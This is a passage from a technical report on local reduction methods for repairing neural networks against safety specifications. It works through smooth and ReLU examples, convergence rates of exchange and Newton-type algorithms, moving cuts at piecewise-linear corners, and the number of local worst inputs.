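In the one-bias network, each cut stays at the input where the verifier found it, while the worst input moves as the weights change. Local reduction lets the constraint move too. Near given weights, it replaces the infinitely many constraints with one for each local worst input, meaning an input whose score is the lowest in its neighbourhood, and treats the position of that input as a function of the weights. *Polytopic Superset Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Optimization* (Li, Kim and Leyffer, 2022) lists local reduction as one of three broad families of methods, alongside exchange and discretisation. Examples and arguments without a named source were worked out for this report.

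### A smooth example

Suppose a model with one weight must satisfy 2θx − x² ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 2. The original weight is 2, and the repair minimises |θ − 2|. The safety score is

$$g(\theta, x) = 1 - 2\theta x + x^2 .$$

The score's slope in x is 2x − 2θ, so for θ between 0 and 2 the worst input is x = θ and the worst score is 1 − θ². The infinitely many constraints reduce to the single constraint θ² ≤ 1, and the nearest safe weight is 1.

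The exchange algorithm does not use this formula. It adds the cut at x = θₖ, which gives

$$\theta_{k+1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\theta_k + \frac{1}{\theta_k}\right) .$$

The weight takes the values 2, 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. Newton's method for the equation θ² = 1 gives the same values. At each step, it replaces the curve with its tangent at the current point and solves the resulting linear equation. The error falls from 1 to 0.25, 0.025 and 0.0003. Each error is at most half the square of the one before, so the convergence is quadratic, although the loop never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic.

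The two methods agree here because the score at a fixed input is linear in θ and there is only one weight. With more weights, the exchange algorithm can be much slower than Newton's method.

### When a worst input moves smoothly

Let inequalities vᵢ(x) ≥ 0 describe X, such as the sides of a box, and let g be twice continuously differentiable. At a local worst input inside X, the gradient of the score with respect to x is zero. On the boundary, it is a combination of the gradients ∇vᵢ of the boundaries that pass through the input, with multipliers μᵢ ≥ 0. Guerra Vázquez, Rückmann and colleagues (2008), in *Generalized semi-infinite programming*, set out three conditions:

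- The gradients ∇vᵢ of those boundaries are linearly independent. A box always satisfies this.
- Every μᵢ is positive (strict complementarity). The score would then fall at a positive rate if the input could leave X through that boundary.
- The function g − Σμᵢvᵢ curves upwards in every direction along the boundaries (the second-order condition). In a box, this concerns only the coordinates that are not at a limit.

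Under these conditions, the worst input solves a system with as many equations as unknowns:

$$\nabla_x g(\theta, x) = \sum_i \mu_i \nabla v_i(x), \qquad v_i(x) = 0 .$$

Here i runs over the boundaries through the input. The first and third conditions make the system's matrix of derivatives invertible. By the implicit function theorem, the system then has a solution x(θ) near the given weights, and this solution is continuously differentiable. Strict complementarity keeps the multipliers positive, so x(θ) stays on the same boundaries and remains a local worst input. If it lies inside X, it moves at the rate

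$$Dx(\theta) = -\left(\nabla^2_{xx} g\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{x\theta}\, g .$$

In the example this is −(1/2)(−2) = 1, which agrees with x = θ.

The starting weight θ = 2 violates strict complementarity. Its worst input lies on the edge x = 2, where the slope of the score is 0, so the multiplier is 0 too. For θ above 2, the worst input would stay at the edge, and for θ below 2, it moves with θ. Gao, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control*, note that a stronger second-order condition can replace strict complementarity. The path x(θ) may then have kinks, but the formula for the gradient still holds.

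That formula is simple. Let φ(θ) = g(θ, x(θ)) be the score at the moving input. Then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, x) \quad \text{at } x = x(\theta) ,$$

with x held fixed during the differentiation. The movement of x adds nothing, because the score has no slope along the boundaries on which x moves. For a smooth network, ordinary backpropagation at the worst input therefore gives the exact slope of the worst score. Second derivatives do depend on the movement:

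$$\nabla^2 \varphi = \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\, g + \nabla^2_{\theta x}\, g \; Dx(\theta) .$$

*Primal-dual path following method for nonlinear semi-infinite programs with semi-definite constraints* (2018) solves a linear system for Dx, then uses Dx to compute them. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is −2, the curvature of 1 − θ².

If every input that attains the worst score meets the three conditions, these inputs are isolated, and a closed and bounded X contains only finitely many of them. Near the given weights, G(θ) is then the minimum of finitely many smooth functions φⱼ(θ), so the repair problem looks like an ordinary smooth problem. According to Guerra Vázquez and colleagues, the conditions hold at every local minimiser when the functions are in general position. It is unclear how far this result applies to networks, because a fixed architecture produces only a narrow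 class of functions.

### Newton steps and their speed

The NEOS Guide's *KKT Reduction Methods* describes a version that was already known from Chebyshev approximation. This version treats the optimality conditions of the repair problem as a system of equations in the weights, the local worst inputs and their multipliers, and solves the system numerically. Guerra Vázquez and colleagues describe another version, which finds all the local worst inputs, takes a few steps of sequential quadratic programming, and then searches for the local worst inputs again. Sequential quadratic programming approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones. Convergence is superlinear close to a well-behaved solution, meaning that the ratio of each error to the previous one tends to 0.

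The exchange algorithm is not always this fast. Seidel and Küfer (2019) show this in *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems*, using a problem much like the smooth example but with a second variable in place of the bound 1. In the notation used here, the score is x² − 2θ₁x + θ₂ for x between −1 and 1, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and the goal is to minimise −θ₁ + 1.5θ₂. The reduced constraint is θ₂ ≥ θ₁², and the solution is (1/3, 1/9).

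The exchange algorithm produces the θ₁ values 1, 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16, …, and from the third value onwards the error halves in every round. Each cut is a tangent to the parabola θ₂ = θ₁², and each new solution lies where two earlier tangents cross. The true solution lies on the parabola, so the algorithm must keep adding tangents to approximate the curve there.

Seidel and Küfer therefore combine the two methods. They keep all the exchange cuts and add one more constraint in each round, which follows the predicted worst input

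$$x_k + Dx(\theta_k)\,(\theta - \theta_k) .$$

The test of local reduction uses θ₁² in place of θ₁, because with θ₁ the prediction would be exact and the method would finish at once. In rounds 2, 3 and 4, the distance to the solution is 0.17, 0.0047 and 0.0000002. The exchange algorithm needs about 20 rounds to get within 0.000001 of the solution.

On the first smooth example, the combined method would begin with an ordinary cut, because strict complementarity fails at θ = 2. That cut gives θ = 1.25. The worst input now lies inside the interval, the prediction x = θ is exact, and the next step gives θ = 1.

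The proof of quadratic convergence assumes that the steps converge to a solution that meets the conditions above, is stable under small changes to the problem, and has only one worst input. If several inputs tie for worst, Seidel and Küfer do not expect the basic method to converge quadratically.

Stability is a problem for ReLU networks if J is a training loss without weight decay. Rescaling a neuron changes neither the loss nor the scores, so a solution belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones. The squared distance from the original weights generally singles out one of them. A full matrix of second derivatives is manageable for an ACAS Xu network, whose 13,305 weights give 177 million entries, or about 1.4 gigabytes in double precision. Much larger networks would need approximations.

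### Why the start matters

The reduction describes the repair problem only in a neighborhood of the current weights, and the size of that neighborhood isn't known in advance. Local reduction with full steps cycles on the same linear model that made the exchange loop cycle when it kept only the newest cut. At the weights (1, 0), the only local worst input is (0, 1), and at the weights (0, 1) it is (1, 0). Local reduction therefore alternates between these weights forever, even though it uses every local worst input at each step.

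Practical versions use shorter steps to prevent this. Pereira and Fernandes, in *Branch-and-Bound Reduction Type Method for Semi-Infinite Programming*, find the local worst inputs by branch and bound and control the steps with a filter line search.

Robot control already uses local reduction in real time. Gao and colleagues' controller updates 20 times per second on a real robot. They model the robot as a padded polygon and its surroundings as a set of points. Every point of the polygon must keep its distance from every obstacle point, so each obstacle point gives infinitely many constraints. Local reduction keeps only the constraint at the part of the polygon closest to that obstacle point. They represent obstacles as points because general convex obstacles would violate the regularity conditions.

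*LoReSIO.jl* (Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2024) presents local-reduction software for problems where the decision variables can be control gains or estimator parameters and the uncertain quantities include disturbances and measurement noise. Choosing the gains in such a problem is close to choosing the weights in repair. No published work seems to use local reduction to repair a neural network, though related work may exist under another name.

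### Worst inputs on kinks

On each linear piece, the score of a ReLU network has no curvature in x, so the second-order condition can hold only if no direction is left to test, which means the worst input is a corner of X. If the network is linear around that corner and the score rises along every edge that leaves it, all three conditions hold. The worst input then stays at the corner when the weights change slightly, and the reduced constraint is the same as the ordinary cut.

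Anywhere else, the classical conditions fail because the worst input lies either on a kink, where the score has no gradient, or on a flat piece, where infinitely many inputs tie for worst.

In the one-bias network, the worst score rises with slope 1 as b increases, but the score at a fixed counterexample has slope 0 on one side and 2 on the other. Neither slope matches that of the worst score, so the simple gradient formula no longer applies.

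The formula that Guerra Vázquez and colleagues give for *generalised* semi-infinite programs, in which the set of inputs may depend on the variables, does work. The kink divides the inputs into the intervals from 0 to b and from b to 2, and the output is linear on each. When a boundary vᵢ(θ, x) ≥ 0 moves with the weights, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla \varphi = \nabla_\theta\, g - \sum_i \mu_i \nabla_\theta v_i .$$

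On the left interval, the output is 2b − x − 1, the moving boundary is b − x ≥ 0, and the multiplier is 1, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1. On the right interval, the output is x − 1 and the boundary is x − b ≥ 0, so the formula gives 0 + 1 = 1. Both intervals now give the true slope. The reduced constraint is b ≥ 1, so a single step from any b between 0 and 1 reaches the optimal repair.

With n inputs, n independent boundaries determine a corner of a linear piece. Each boundary gives a linear equation in x, with coefficients that depend on the weights, so the corner x(θ) solves a system

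$$M(\theta)\, x = q(\theta) .$$

The corner moves smoothly as the weights change, as long as M(θ) is invertible. For ACAS Xu, the corner is the solution to a system of five equations. If exactly n independent boundaries meet at the corner and the score rises in every direction away from it, the corner remains a local worst input under small changes to the weights.

A small change in the weights can tilt a flat piece in any direction, so following only one of its tied inputs is not enough. Constraints at all the corners cover the whole piece, because a linear function takes its minimum over the piece at a corner.

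### Cuts that follow a corner

A safe network scores at least 0 at every input in X. So whatever rule we use to choose an input x(θ) in X for each θ, every safe network satisfies g(θ, x(θ)) ≥ 0. The exchange loop can therefore use moving cuts without excluding any safe weights. An ordinary cut is the special case where x(θ) is the same for every θ.

For a ReLU network on a box, these cuts can make the loop stop even without a margin. Each corner has a label that records which hidden neurons are active on its linear piece, which alternative in the requirement determines the score there, and which n boundaries meet at the corner. For any other weights θ, the same label gives a system M(θ)x = q(θ). If its solution lies outside the box, each out-of-range coordinate is moved to its nearest limit. If the system has no unique solution, the cut imposes no constraint.

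For any counterexample the verifier returns, the score is linear on the piece that contains it, so a linear program can find a corner of that piece with an equal or lower score. The loop then adds the moving cut for that corner's label. As long as the master step returns weights that satisfy the cuts, no later counterexample at a corner can have the same label. There are finitely many labels, so the loop must stop.

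An early-exit verifier is enough for this argument. Proposition 4.1 also still applies, because every safe network satisfies the moving cuts.

This does not conflict with the one-bias network's endless run, which used fixed cuts. A moving cut on the first neuron's kink requires b ≥ 1 immediately. If all seven weights may change and the objective is |b| + 10d, where d is the total change in the other six, the cut still gives b = 1. This is because changing those six by d lowers the required bias by at most about 5.4d but adds 10d to the objective.

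The number of labels gives no practical limit on the running time, because it can grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Moving cuts also make the master problem harder, since x(θ) is a ratio of polynomials in the weights. An experiment on ACAS Xu would have to show whether moving cuts save enough rounds to make up for the harder master problem. A small margin would still be useful against rounding errors.

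### Smooth activations

The score is smooth if the requirement is a single inequality and the network uses smooth activations, such as tanh or GELU. GELU multiplies a value a by the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If the requirement joins alternatives with "or", as φ2 does, the score still has kinks where two alternatives tie.

Smoothness speeds up the exchange algorithm only close to the solution. Replacing the first ReLU in the one-bias network with the softplus function ln(1 + e^(100a))/100 rounds off the kink over a width of roughly 1/100. The worst input is still x = b, and backpropagation now gives the correct slope of 1. The smallest safe bias is about 0.98614.

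| Cuts | Distance to the safe bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0043 |
| 7 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 0.000004 |

The distance roughly halves with each cut, as it does with a ReLU, as long as it is much larger than the width of the rounded kink. Once the distance falls below that width, convergence becomes quadratic. A sharper activation would delay the switch to quadratic convergence.

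The second-order condition can also fail in a smooth network. If an MNIST classifier has 100 neurons in its first hidden layer, its output depends on at most 100 independent combinations of the 784 pixels. A worst input can therefore meet the condition only if at most 100 pixels lie strictly between their limits, which leaves at least 684 at a limit. This is plausible for robustness properties, where each pixel's permitted range is small and moving a pixel to one end of that range often lowers the score.

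### How many local worst inputs there can be

Local reduction has to follow every local worst input that could become a counterexample after the next step, and there can be a huge number of them. On the interval from −2 to 2, the function

$$2 - \max(0, x+2) + 2\max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x-1)$$

has the shape of a W with its lowest points at −1 and 1. A network that adds up one such function per input needs four hidden neurons for each input and has 2ⁿ local worst inputs. For five inputs, that is 32. For 784 inputs, it is about 10^236, from only 3,136 neurons.

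Not all local worst inputs matter in every step. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d at every input, we can ignore all inputs whose score is at least L·d when taking a step of length d. Branch and bound can find the rest by keeping every part of X whose lower bound is below L·d. This filter does not help in the W example, because all the local worst inputs have the same score. The exchange loop with moving cuts doesn't need a complete list of local worst inputs in any round, since it adds only the corners it derives from actual counterexamples.
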